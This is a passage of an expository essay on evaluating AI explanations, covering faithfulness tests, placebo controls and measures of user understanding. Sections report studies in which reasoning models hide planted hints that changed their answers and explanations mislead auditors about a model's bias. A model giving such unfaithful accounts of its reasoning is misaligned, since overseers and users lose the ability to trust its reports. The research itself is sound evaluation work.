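Calculating the theoretic value first saves money, because a low value can rule out a task before anyone pays for a trial. It also makes the trial's result easier to interpret, since a gain of 0.03 is impressive if the maximum possible gain was 0.04 but disappointing if it was 0.3.

The third value can exceed the first two, however. When the risks are 0.45 and 0.35, the first two are both zero. But doctors who have been giving everyone in the 0.45 group a biopsy would score 0.475, and an explanation that persuaded them to stop would gain 0.025. The paper acknowledges that the behavioural value can exceed the theoretic value when people start below the baseline. A designer should also compare users' current scores with the baseline. If they fall below it, a simple rule ("no biopsies at this level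 of risk") would gain as much as the explanation and cost less.

Some evidence suggests that designing for the human-complementary value works. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) had 421 people estimate house prices, first alone and then with help from an AI. They disguised two of the six facts about each house as "Feature X" and "Feature Y", so that people could make little use of them. One AI model used all six facts and another used only the four that people could interpret, but the two were about equally accurate. Participants saw either no explanation, SHAP values, or SHAP values with the features highlighted where the model had information that people tended to miss.

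With the model that used all six facts, participants' average error fell by 5.96 percentage points without an explanation, 5.88 with SHAP values and 6.94 with the highlighting. The SHAP values added nothing to the advice, but pointing out what people had missed helped. With the other model, which had less to add, the highlighted version reduced error by only 5.31 points. The gap in knowledge was artificial, and Guo and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. To use such highlighting, a hospital would first have to find out what its own doctors miss.

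### The chest X-ray example

Guo, Ustun and Hullman applied the biopsy utilities to MIMIC, a collection of hospital records with chest X-rays, although no biopsies were involved. They counted a patient as having heart disease if certain blood test results exceeded thresholds for the patient's age, and chose 0.5 as the score for no biopsy for demonstration. The theoretic value came to about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline score. By their reasoning, this is enough to make the task worth studying. It is a poor guide to how much a real hospital would gain, because a different score for no biopsy could change it greatly.

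They then trained a model to predict heart disease from the X-rays and compared four kinds of explanation: LIME, SHAP, the most similar patient with the same prediction, and the most similar patient with the opposite prediction. For each, they calculated how much better an ideal reasoner would do with only the explanation than with no information, R(Z) − R(∅). The two example-based explanations would help this reasoner more than LIME and SHAP would. All four would help much less than the X-rays, so a doctor would still need to look at the image even with the best explanation.

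This ranking should not be the basis for choosing an explanation. It assumes a reasoner who interprets any explanation perfectly but does not see the X-ray, whereas a doctor sees the X-ray and may misinterpret the explanation. An attribution that carries little information on its own might draw the doctor's attention to a shadow they had missed, while a similar patient's case might add nothing to what they already know. The paper warns that the ranking may not match how well the explanations work in practice.

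### Auditing a language model

The same paper extends the method to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal workings of AI models. An auditor decides whether to flag a language model as having been trained on toxic text. Guo, Ustun and Hullman trained one model on toxic online comments and another on non-toxic ones, and assigned one of the two at random to each test prompt. The auditor sees the prompt, the model's continuation and an explanation, and scores 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The explanation gives short descriptions of the one to five most important features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into separate features.

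Hullman argues that without this much detail, "detect whether a model was trained on toxic data" could mean a dozen different tasks. For example, an auditor might see one continuation or hundreds, and models trained on toxic data might be common or rare. She adds that researchers who want a more practical test could instead check whether a fix based on the features makes the model less toxic.

One of the case's two weaknesses is that another language model, Qwen3-14B, stood in for the auditors and made the decisions with and without the explanations. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives reason to doubt such substitutes. In a task of telling AI-written text from human writing, a language model standing in for participants was right 76.4% of the time, while people given the same kind of explanations did little better than chance. When the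 researchers tuned the explanations on simulated decisions, people's accuracy was only 55.2%. Tuning them on real people's decisions raised it to 66.7% for human-written texts and 60.8% for AI-written ones.

The other weakness is that the no-gain result assumes the inputs and the prediction fully determine the explanation. This is reasonable for a hospital with one fixed model. But an auditor doesn't know which model they are looking at, and two models could give the same answer to a prompt for different internal reasons. A description of those reasons could then give even an ideal reasoner information that the prompt and answer do not. Explanations of a model's internals may therefore be more useful to an auditor than the result suggests.

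### What users know that the records do not

The theoretic value can be too low when a doctor has information that the model lacks, such as that a patient looks grey. The calculation found nothing to gain for the patients with risks of 0.45 and 0.35. But suppose the doctor also knows the family history, which divides the 0.45 group equally into patients with risks of 0.65 and 0.25. Those at 0.65 should have a biopsy, so the possible gain rises from zero to almost 0.04. An explanation might help the doctor achieve this gain by making clear that the model did not use family history.

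Guo, Ustun and Hullman reply that an evaluator can use people's unaided decisions as a signal of what they know. If doctors act on family history, their decisions will predict disease better than the recorded inputs alone, and adding those decisions to the calculation will raise the upper limit.

This works only for knowledge that people act on. If a doctor notices the family history but defers to the AI, the data will not show that the doctor noticed it, and an explanation might help most by getting people to use such knowledge. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers who work with an algorithm, proves that observational data alone cannot in general show whether experts use private information to choose their actions. The researchers turned to the advisers' written logs of their meetings with students. A hospital could similarly ask doctors to note why they departed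 from the score. When users are likely to know things that the model does not, a theoretic value near zero is a weak reason to abandon an explanation.

### When the inputs are too rich

No two X-rays are identical, so if an analyst estimates the risk for each image from past records, each image has exactly one outcome and the "ideal reasoner" seems to know every answer in advance. In the biopsy example, this reasoner would score 0.7 by ordering biopsies only for the 40% of patients who are ill. The patient's hospital number would also appear to be worth 0.2, although it does not help predict illness.

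Guo, Ustun and Hullman sort similar cases into clusters. They estimate the risk in each cluster from half the records and check the resulting decisions on the other half. They then choose the clustering with the highest score among those whose scores on the two halves differ by less than a small tolerance (0.01 in the X-ray example).

Clustering prevents absurd results but discards detail. A radiologist may see a difference between two X-rays that the clustering treats as the same, and could then beat the supposed upper limit. The paper proposes that any later trial also show people the clustered information. That keeps the mathematics consistent but gives doctors who normally read individual X-rays an unfamiliar task. For detailed inputs such as X-rays, it seems better to treat the theoretic value as a rough estimate of the room for improvement and to test doctors on the images they normally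 use.

### Values missing from the utility function

Doctors may disagree about how bad a missed disease is, or judge it differently for younger and older patients. For such cases, the paper proposes repeating the calculation for every threshold at which someone might switch from one action to the other, and reporting the worst result. Taken literally, this is too strict. In the example with risks of 0.7 and 0.1, a threshold of 0.9 makes the gain zero, because nobody would get a biopsy. Trying only the range of thresholds that doctors would defend is more useful. If they all put the threshold between 0.3 and 0.6, the possible gain is at least 0.05.

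Trying different thresholds doesn't help when the utility function leaves out something that matters. One reader of Jessica Hullman's blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* imagined an AI counsellor that correctly advises a student not to major in physics because she would probably regret it. If the explanation is that the department mistreats women, she might enrol out of indignation. Her decision would score worse on expected regret, but it might be better by her own values. Another reader argued that a radiologist legally responsible for mistakes may refuse to use a tool that gives no reasons. An explanation that got the radiologist to use the tool could then be worth having, even if it made the decisions slightly less accurate.

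Hullman agreed with the first reader that a fuller account should cover cases where the formal problem leaves out part of what matters. According to the paper, some choices, such as which unusual start-up to fund, are also hard to score from past data. But she doubted that such difficulties are usually why explanation research is vague. As far as she could tell, researchers struggle to state clear goals even for tasks that suit this kind of calculation.

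Her reply is fair to researchers who have never said what their explanation is for, but a lender or hospital that has said so still faces a practical problem. Chan's participants gave up profit after learning that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers, so the explanation would count as harmful under a utility function that includes only repayments. A lender that objects to such penalties needs to include them in the utility function before the trial. Otherwise, it could reject the explanation for prompting decisions it wanted its staff to make.

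## Testing the quality of the explanation itself

Even when the calculation leaves room for improvement, an explanation may misdescribe the model, change from one run to the next, or leave out the input that decided the case. A developer can find these faults without recruiting users.

A narrative explaining an electricity forecast contains several claims that can be checked. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, trained a model to forecast one French household's weekly consumption from the previous seven weeks' use, the time of year and the number of public holidays. They had language models turn the SHAP values behind each forecast into a short narrative for lay readers. For one week in November 2009, the forecast was 175.44 kilowatt-hours. GPT-4o's narrative started from the model's average output of 177.37 and said that the time of year had raised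 the forecast by 24.0, while consumption one week earlier had lowered it by 11.8 and consumption six weeks earlier by 13.5. The last line was "You can reasonably trust the prediction", with a suggested margin of 25.

| Property | How to check it | The November narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Change inputs and see whether the model responds as the explanation implies | The figures match the SHAP values, but the text has the season raising the forecast "slightly", though it was the largest influence |
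| Stability | Explain the same case several times, then some nearly identical cases | Unknown: GPT-4o wrote it once, at a setting that lets the wording vary between runs |
| Completeness | Add up the contributions and list what is missing | The nine SHAP values account for the whole forecast; the narrative gives three of them |
| Clarity | Compare length, units and technical terms with what readers know | "Lag_6" and "R²" appear in a text for people with no statistics |
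| Plausibility | Have people or a language model rate how convincing it is | GPT-4o's narratives averaged 4.29 out of 5 for text quality in an earlier study |

None of these checks would have revealed that the forecast was poor, because an explanation can be faithful to a bad forecast. The household used 208.20 kWh that week, well outside the suggested margin.

### Checking faithfulness by changing inputs

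*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) lists two common ways a model's written reasoning can be unfaithful. It can include something that was not part of the real reasoning, or leave out something that mattered to the answer. Other explanations can fail in the same two ways, so a tester needs to make two kinds of change, one to test for each.

The tester first changes an input that the explanation lists as important, keeps everything else the same and runs the model again. If the output stays the same or changes in the wrong direction, the explanation is suspect. The tester then changes an input that the explanation leaves out or ranks low. If the output changes a lot, the explanation understates that input's importance.

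*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used this method to investigate an error in how Google's Gemma-3-27B described a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The model's descriptions usually gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, but the code returns numbers from 2 to 11. One possible explanation was that the names "max" and "min" caused the error, so the researchers renamed them "a" and "b" and left the arithmetic unchanged. They collected 30 responses to each version because a language model can answer the same prompt differently. The error appeared in 26 of 30 responses before the change and 1 of 30 after it.

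It is easy to forget to alter the low-ranked inputs as well. When Lukassen and colleagues altered the three inputs with the largest SHAP values, the forecast moved by at least 5% in 52 of 60 weeks. They were preparing a different experiment and did not alter the low-ranked inputs for comparison, so we cannot tell from this figure whether SHAP picked the right three.

Changing one input at a time can also hide a real influence. For example, the lender's model refuses credit if either the loan is too large or the income is too low. If an applicant has both problems, the model still refuses credit when the tester corrects only one, so the tester might conclude that neither matters. Changing inputs together avoids this, but some combinations are impossible, such as a 25-year-old with 30 years in the same job. The model's response to such a case is a poor guide to how it treats real applicants.

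Some developers check only whether an explanation reproduces the model's outputs. *How do I fool you?*, by Lakkaraju and Bastani, addresses the concern that an explanation can reproduce them well and still not reflect the model's biases. Suppose a lender's model uses ethnicity, which is closely correlated with postcode in the lender's data. An explanation that mentioned only postcodes could match nearly every decision and leave a reviewer believing that the model does not use ethnicity. Changing an applicant's ethnicity in the input while keeping the postcode the same would expose the omission.

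An explanation also needs to connect the right input to the model's behaviour, not just mention it. Karvonen and colleagues had an AI agent predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Three tools that describe a model's internal activity did not improve the agent's predictions. The tools' output almost always mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. For one tool, an explicit statement that the feature caused the behaviour appeared in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit changed the behaviour.

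### Why plausibility is different

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a reader, which depends partly on what the reader already believes. Faithfulness depends on how the model reached its answer. An explanation can easily be both plausible and faithful when the model is right for the usual reasons, but the two are more likely to conflict when the model is wrong. For example, a model might misread simple arithmetic in a program because the parameter names misled it. An explanation that reports this will seem odd, and the oddness can help a programmer decide whether to trust the answer. A developer who keeps rewriting explanations until readers find them convincing may remove that warning.

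In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much a reasoning step's apparent importance can differ from its effect on the answer. They repeatedly restarted a language model from successive points in its written reasoning and recorded how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, a step suggesting an error in the problem setup did not change the probability of reaching that answer, while a similar-looking step suggesting an error in one point's coordinates raised it from about 52% to 94%. Language models that read the text identified the influential steps better than a simple baseline, but fell well short of what was achievable.

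How closely a language model's displayed reasoning reflects what produced its answer depends on the task and the model. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, put an error into one step of a model's correct reasoning, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. With the small model Gemma-2-9B, this led to a wrong answer in only 3.9% of cases on school-level maths, so the model was mostly not relying on the written step. The figure rose to 22.3% on general knowledge questions and 40.9% on hard reasoning problems. ("Decorative" in the title refers to reasoning that does not affect the model's answer, whatever its effect on readers.) Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, planted hints in multiple-choice questions for 12 reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. A keyword count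 found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the thinking text but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a user who sees only the answer would miss most of them. The rates also depend on how they are measured, since three ways of classifying the same responses gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A developer who wants to show users a model's reasoning therefore has to test that model on the tasks those users will bring.

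### The placebo control

If people behave differently when they see an explanation, they may be responding to the presence of text beside the advice rather than to the explanation's content. A placebo control tests this by adding a third group, which sees an explanation written for a different case. Comparing this group with the one that sees no explanation estimates the effect of having any text, while comparing it with the group that sees the real explanation estimates the further effect of an explanation that matches the case.

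The idea comes from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), in which an experimenter asked 120 people who were about to use a university photocopier for permission to go first. The experimenter gave no reason, a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). When the experimenter had fewer pages than the other person, 60% agreed when given no reason, 93% when given the empty reason and 94% when given the real one. When the experimenter had more pages, the empty reason was no more effective than giving no reason, with 24% agreeing in both cases, compared with 42% for the real reason.

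This experiment is weak evidence that any reason will do, even for the small favour, though writers often cite it as proof. Each small-favour group had only 15 or 16 people. *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, combines the results for both sizes of favour and finds that the empty reason raised agreement from 37.5% to 50%, with a standard error of about 11 percentage points. The post also describes two photocopier experiments that Folkes published in 1985. They used somewhat different wording and did not reproduce the result. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not.

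The photocopier experiment does not show that empty explanations of AI advice are harmless when the stakes are high, because it varied how much effort it took to agree, not the stakes. For a busy doctor, following an alert may take less effort than checking it, even when a lot depends on the decision.

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to software. Thirty people used a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw real ones about calories and the system's certainty, and ten saw placebic ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

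Nobody chose the salad without an explanation, while four people did in each of the other groups. Eight of the ten people with placebic explanations felt they had understood how the algorithm processed the data, compared with six with real explanations and two with none. (In a later study using chess, people were likewise about as satisfied with placebic explanations as with useful ones.)

With only ten people in each group, the result is only suggestive, and Eiband and colleagues reported no significance tests. The placebo also had some content, because it promised that users would "reach the best result with the recommendation", a claim that the group with no explanations did not see. All four people in the placebo group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so some of them may have been responding to that promise.

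An empty explanation does not always make people more likely to follow an AI. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues had people guess whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible but unfaithful explanations than when it gave none.

### Highly rated narratives that did not help

Lukassen and colleagues tested the electricity narratives much more thoroughly. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote a narrative for every week of the 60-week test period. The same two models then acted as judges, instructed to answer as someone with a limited background in statistics, and made 2,730 judgments across five experiments. In each comparison below, the judges had the forecast, the inputs and the SHAP values, whether or not they also had narratives.

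| Task | Correct without narratives | Correct with narratives |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| 2. The same task, with a placebo group added | 45.0% | 47.9% (placebo: 45.8%) |
| 3. Predict how the forecast would respond to changed inputs | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| 4. Study five earlier weeks, with or without narratives, then estimate the error for a new week | 36.4% | 40.5% |
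| 5. Decide whether a forecast is reliable: normal inputs | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| 5. Decide whether a forecast is reliable: corrupted inputs | 30.0% | 15.0% |

None of the differences in the first four tasks was statistically significant. The small apparent loss in the first task was probably not caused by the narratives. Some responses had no readable confidence rating, and the researchers counted these as wrong. Excluding those responses, accuracy was 46.7% without a narrative and 46.5% with one.

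For the fifth task, Lukassen and colleagues corrupted the record of recent consumption, making it far too low in the cold months and far too high in the warm ones. They ran the forecasting model and SHAP again on the false figures and had the language models write new narratives. Judges without narratives recognised 30% of the resulting forecasts as unreliable, compared with 15% for judges with narratives, a clearly significant drop. The researchers hypothesise that a narrative makes strange inputs seem sensible. The narratives described the SHAP values faithfully, so checking them against those values would not have caught the problem.

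Most of the evidence for this drop comes from one judge. DeepSeek-R1 recognised 55% of the unreliable forecasts without a narrative and 29% with one. GPT-4o recognised few in either case (5% and 0.8%), so its rate could not drop by much.

Neither judge was a person, and although Lukassen and colleagues think the gap between quality and usefulness could be larger for people, they did not test this. Language models were also poor substitutes for people in the experiment on detecting AI-written text. Trials of narratives with human participants are better evidence of how readers respond. This study does show that a high rating for a text need not predict its effect, even on the kind of model that wrote it.

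The study detected no gain in accuracy, but its first four results do not rule out real effects either. In the fourth task, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 25% reduction in the odds of a correct answer to a more than fourfold increase. A further analysis estimated the probability that each effect was too small to matter. The researchers had set 95% as the threshold for concluding that there was practically no effect, and the probabilities for the real narratives were between 13% and 35%.

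The evidence on confidence is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract reports that narratives inflate confidence and attributes this to the presence of text rather than its content. In the first experiment, average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.33 when judges had only the forecast and inputs, 3.81 when they also had the SHAP values and the model's accuracy figures, and 3.92 when a narrative was added. The increase from adding the narrative was not significant (p = 0.62).

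In the second experiment, the real narratives raised confidence significantly, from 3.81 to 3.95. The placebo narratives raised it to 3.90, a borderline result (p = 0.051). The difference between real and placebo narratives was not significant, but this does not show that they work equally well. The other three experiments found no detectable effect of narratives on confidence.

These placebos also conveyed some information. The narratives for different weeks could repeat the same information about the model's overall accuracy, so a placebo might include something true. It might also contain a forecast that visibly differed from the one on the screen. An ideal placebo would match the real explanation in length and style, contain nothing useful about the case and give no sign of being a mistake. Such a placebo is hard to write, so a tester should record what each placebo still conveys.

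### Wrong explanations for right advice

There is evidence that the content of explanations matters, at least among people. In *Don't be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) had 160 people classify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Participants classified six images alone, then twelve with whatever support their group received, then six more alone. GPT-4o supplied the explanations and the advice, which was always correct. Some explanations were wrong because they described features that did not belong to the style GPT-4o had named.

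| Group (40 people each) | Correct during the supported stage | Correct afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| Advice alone | 87.9% | 65.4% |
| Advice with correct explanations | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Advice with wrong explanations | 86.0% | 63.3% |

People given wrong explanations were significantly less accurate than people given correct ones while they had the AI's help, by 6.5 percentage points (p = 0.021). The gap was 9.2 points afterwards, but this result is less certain (p = 0.085) and is significant only at the paper's lenient threshold of 0.1. People given wrong explanations were not significantly less accurate than people given advice alone at either stage.

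Wrong explanations showed one sign of harm compared with advice alone. At the end, participants described each style in their own words, and a language model scored their answers. Those who had seen wrong explanations scored 54.6%, against 62.4% for those who had seen only the advice (p = 0.046). People who learn a task from an AI may therefore learn its wrong reasons as well as its correct answers. This would matter most in training, or wherever staff must sometimes work without the system.

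The advice was always right, so anyone who followed it blindly would have scored 100%, and the experiment could not test whether explanations help people catch bad advice. Participants who were shown wrong explanations rejected the advice most often. Spitzer and colleagues describe this as overreliance, but rejecting correct advice is underreliance.

The study also tested whether the explanations were true of the buildings, not whether they were faithful to the model. GPT-4o could have written an accurate account of Art Deco that had nothing to do with how it classified the picture. Someone learning architecture might find an accurate account more valuable than a faithful one, but an auditor checking how the system works would need the explanation to be faithful.

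### What a quality score licenses

A failed faithfulness test is reason enough to repair or withdraw an explanation that people will use to understand, audit or contest a model's decisions. Passing justifies the claim that the explanation describes the model accurately on cases like those tested, but not that the model is right or that users will make better decisions.

A rating of the text supports weaker conclusions. The scores of 4.0 to 4.8 out of 5 in the earlier study of electricity narratives covered plausibility, coherence and comprehensibility. They do not show that the narratives matched the SHAP values, let alone that the SHAP values were a good guide to the model. A buyer told that a product's explanations score 4.7 for "quality" should ask which property was measured, and whether people or a language model gave the score.

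The buyer should also ask which cases the vendor used in its tests. The electricity narratives looked harmless and perhaps slightly helpful on normal inputs. The harm appeared only when the inputs were wrong, so a test set of only clean records would have missed it.

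## Testing whether users understand

An explanation can describe a model accurately and still leave readers with a wrong idea of how the model behaves. Asking them whether they understood often won't reveal this. For example, a lender's model refuses credit if the loan is too large or the income too low. An applicant who earns $25,000 asks to borrow $24,000, and the loan officer reads: "Refused. The loan is above $20,000 and the income is below $30,000. Either is enough for a refusal, and nothing else counts." A researcher could measure three things about this explanation, and people often call all three "understanding".

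| Measure | Sample question | What the answer reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | "I was satisfied with this explanation." (agree or disagree, 1 to 7) | Whether the officer liked it |
| Felt understanding | "I understand why the system refused this application." (1 to 7) | Whether the officer believes they understood it |
| Tested understanding | "If the applicant earned $35,000 and nothing else changed, would the system still refuse?" | Whether the officer can work out what the model would do |

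The system would still refuse, because the loan is too large. An officer who skimmed the text and remembered only the low income would get this wrong, yet could honestly say they were satisfied and understood the refusal.

Some survey questions measure only whether users feel they understand, even though they appear to test understanding. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) compares ways of presenting a language model's answers to science and maths problems. Participants answered the question, "Did the AI reasoning help you understand how the model reached its answer?" They had no way to check whether it had, so a "yes" shows only that the reasoning seemed helpful to them.

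### Asking users to predict the model

A common test of understanding is simulatability, a user's ability to predict the model's output. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions. In *forward simulation*, people predict the output for a given case. In *counterfactual simulation*, they see a case with its output and explanation, then predict the output for a modified version of the case.

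Forward simulation is easy to spoil. If people can see the explanation for the very case they are predicting, a phrase like "the income is below the limit" gives away the answer. One solution is to let people study explanations of some cases and then ask them about new ones without explanations. Counterfactual simulation avoids the problem if the question requires people to apply the explanation and not just repeat it. For the lender's explanation, a tester might consider these questions:

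| Question | Right answer | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Which two facts led to the refusal? | Loan size and income | Only reading, since the answer is in the text |
| What if the applicant earned $35,000 and still wanted $24,000? | Refuse | Whether the officer grasped that either fault is enough |
| What if the applicant earned $35,000 and wanted $15,000? | Approve | The same rule, in a case where always answering "refuse" fails |
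| What about someone who earns $28,000, wants $5,000 and has never missed a payment? | Refuse | Whether the officer is predicting the model or judging the borrower |

People who know the job can often guess a good model's output without understanding the model, so a tester needs some cases that the model gets wrong. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), an early set of simulation tests with more than 2,000 responses, balanced its cases so that people could not succeed by giving the true answer every time.

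People also need to make the same predictions without the explanation, to show how much it helped. In the counterfactual test in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, users predicted the model's response to altered inputs, then did so again with explanations of its original predictions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also has two phases, and uses both people and language models to make the predictions. But people may improve in the second phase simply because they are thinking about the question again. A comparison group that answers twice without seeing an explanation would show how much of the gain comes from repetition.

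The explanation must also contain enough information to answer the test question. Xuan and colleagues pointed out that a SHAP chart does not show what would happen if a feature changed. If a tester asks about such a change, the options should include "cannot tell from this chart", which may be the right answer.

Explanations can make predictions worse as well as better. Karvonen and colleagues had five language models predict how another model would respond to altered prompts, with or without that model's explanation of its original behaviour. The explanations made no difference at first. After the researchers trained the models that wrote them, the explanations helped the weaker predictors but hurt the stronger ones, because the explanations were confident and specific but often wrong. If the same is true of people, a vendor who tests an explanation on novices could miss the harm it does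 to experts.

### Evidence that the measures come apart

*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) compared useful explanations with placebic ones in a task that few people know how to do, choosing the best age to claim US Social Security retirement benefits. Claiming later means larger monthly payments but fewer years of them. The 189 participants answered ten practice scenarios and saw the best age after each one. One group saw nothing else. Another also got placebic explanations, such as a statement that filing at 70 would produce the most benefits. The third group also got what the researchers call actionable explanations, such as a statement that someone with a long lifespan should file later to increase the monthly payments. Everyone then did ten new scenarios without explanations.

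In the test, people who had seen actionable explanations missed the best age by an average of 2.52 years, against 3.05 years for the placebic group and 2.87 years for the group without explanations. The actionable group's error was statistically significantly smaller than the placebic group's (p = 0.0025), but not than that of the group without explanations (p = 0.073). The actionable group did earn significantly higher bonuses for accuracy than either of the others. Yet the actionable and placebic groups' satisfaction with the AI agent was within half a point on a seven-point scale.

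The results for the other ratings are less clear. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they said the explanations had helped them understand, but Shymanski and colleagues could not show that their ratings were equivalent. People who gave higher ratings also tended to make smaller errors (r = −0.32). This is weaker support for ratings than it seems, because participants filled in the survey after a test that had shown them their error and bonus after each scenario. They may have rated the explanations highly because they knew they had done well.

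Users' ratings of their own understanding can also fail to show a real improvement, so a designer who relies on them might drop an explanation that works. In *What kind of technology transparency do users appreciate?*, Hein, Ullrich and colleagues (2025) showed 293 people, mostly students, screens from a weather app and a sleep-tracking app. The screens came with a short written explanation, a graph or neither. For each app, participants rated the statement "I have understood the functioning of the app" from 1 to 7 and chose which of four descriptions best matched how it worked. The written explanation significantly improved their choices compared with no explanation, but it did not significantly raise their ratings.

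Across the whole study, users' self-rated understanding was only weakly correlated with their tested understanding (r = 0.13). Satisfaction with the explanation was correlated with self-rated understanding (r = 0.48) but not detectably with tested understanding (r = 0.08). The true correlation between self-rated and actual understanding is probably somewhat stronger than 0.13, because one multiple-choice question per app is a crude test and the average self-rating was 6.05 out of 7, which left little room for people who understood more to rate themselves higher.

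Reasoning traces have a similar problem. For *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) had 559 people use an AI chatbot to help solve ten logic problems of the kind used in US law school admissions. The researchers preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses and plans in advance. One group saw only the AI's answers, another also saw a summary of the reasoning, and another saw a full reasoning trace before they could reveal the answer.

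| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of ten | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Problems people thought they had solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

Summaries significantly raised trust without improving performance. Full traces raised trust too, but people who saw them solved significantly fewer problems. They thought they had solved about as many as everyone else. In all three groups, people's estimates of their scores were almost unrelated to their actual scores.

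The result for summaries is easier to interpret than the result for full traces. GPT-5 produced the answers in both the answer-only and summary groups. GPT-5 does not show its full reasoning, so Fernandes and colleagues used a different model, gpt-oss-20b, for the full traces, and hid its answers behind a button. They chose problems on which both models got five out of ten right, which rules out a simple difference in accuracy. But the lower scores could still have come from the hidden answers or the way gpt-oss-20b writes, rather than the length of the traces.

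Participants in the study did not have to predict the AI's answers, so the results cannot show whether the traces taught them anything about the model. Those who said that they planned, monitored and evaluated their own thinking when working with AI overestimated their scores slightly more than others did. This is a reason to distrust that kind of self-report as well, so a company can't establish that its staff use AI critically by asking them.

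In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), participants rated the long traces of the reasoning model R1 as less comprehensible, predictable and faithful than summaries and other alternatives, and more demanding to read. But these ratings, too, measure only how the traces seemed to readers.

### Understanding the model without deciding better

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* treats simulatability as a measure of how useful an explanation is. This is plausible, since an officer who can predict the model should be better able to notice when it is about to make a mistake. The main evidence that this can fail predates 2025, and most of it comes from members of the public doing tasks that were not their job.

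*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared two kinds of explanation for a simulated AI's judgements about food. For each of 24 photographed plates, the AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients, and it was right 75% of the time. The explanations either showed four similar plates or listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. In another, 102 people made the judgement themselves, most of them with the AI's advice.

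| | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the AI's decision | 64% | 64% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The prediction test did not show that similar plates would help people catch many more of the AI's errors than ingredient lists would. People's preferences were misleading. Most of those predicting the AI's answers preferred the similar plates (62%), but most of those making decisions preferred the ingredient lists (63%), even though the lists left them worse at catching errors.

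Overall, these explanations helped people decide. People who received advice with an explanation made the right decision 74% of the time, compared with 68% for those who received advice alone. The advice-alone group had only 19 people, but Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

They suggest that the two tasks gave different results because a prediction task forces people to study the explanation, while people making a decision can ignore it. In a small follow-up that supports this, 11 people thought aloud while making the decisions, and eight preferred the similar plates, as people in the prediction task had. Talking may have made them pay more attention to the explanations. Think-aloud sessions may therefore lead designers to overestimate how carefully people will read an explanation at work.

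Explanations can also fail for reasons other than inattention. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), 3,800 people across four experiments estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some participants saw the model's formula, including how much it added to the price for each bathroom, and others saw only its prediction. The formula used either two features or eight. Participants predicted the model's output for each apartment before making their own estimate, but understanding the model did not lead to better decisions.

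In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting the model's output. But for ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model as a black box, even though following them more closely would have made them more accurate. For an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the model's price was far too high because it added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who could not.

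Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found the same thing when they repeated the experiment with lower prices. Their explanation is that the formula gave people so much to read that they overlooked the strange layout. In another experiment, the gap essentially disappeared when a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual. People who saw the eight-feature formula were also the worst at predicting the model's prices, worse even than those who saw no formula, which fits this explanation. However, the finding about errors rests largely on one imaginary apartment, which has no true price. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who saw the formula stayed about as close to the model's price as the others did, but they estimated the selling price less accurately.

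Better understanding may also leave decisions unchanged. *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (Martens, Hinns and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to turn SHAP values into short narratives. In one of the paper's surveys, 68 people played a bank employee and answered each type of question once with a narrative and once with a SHAP chart.

| Question | Narrative | SHAP chart |
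|---|---|---|
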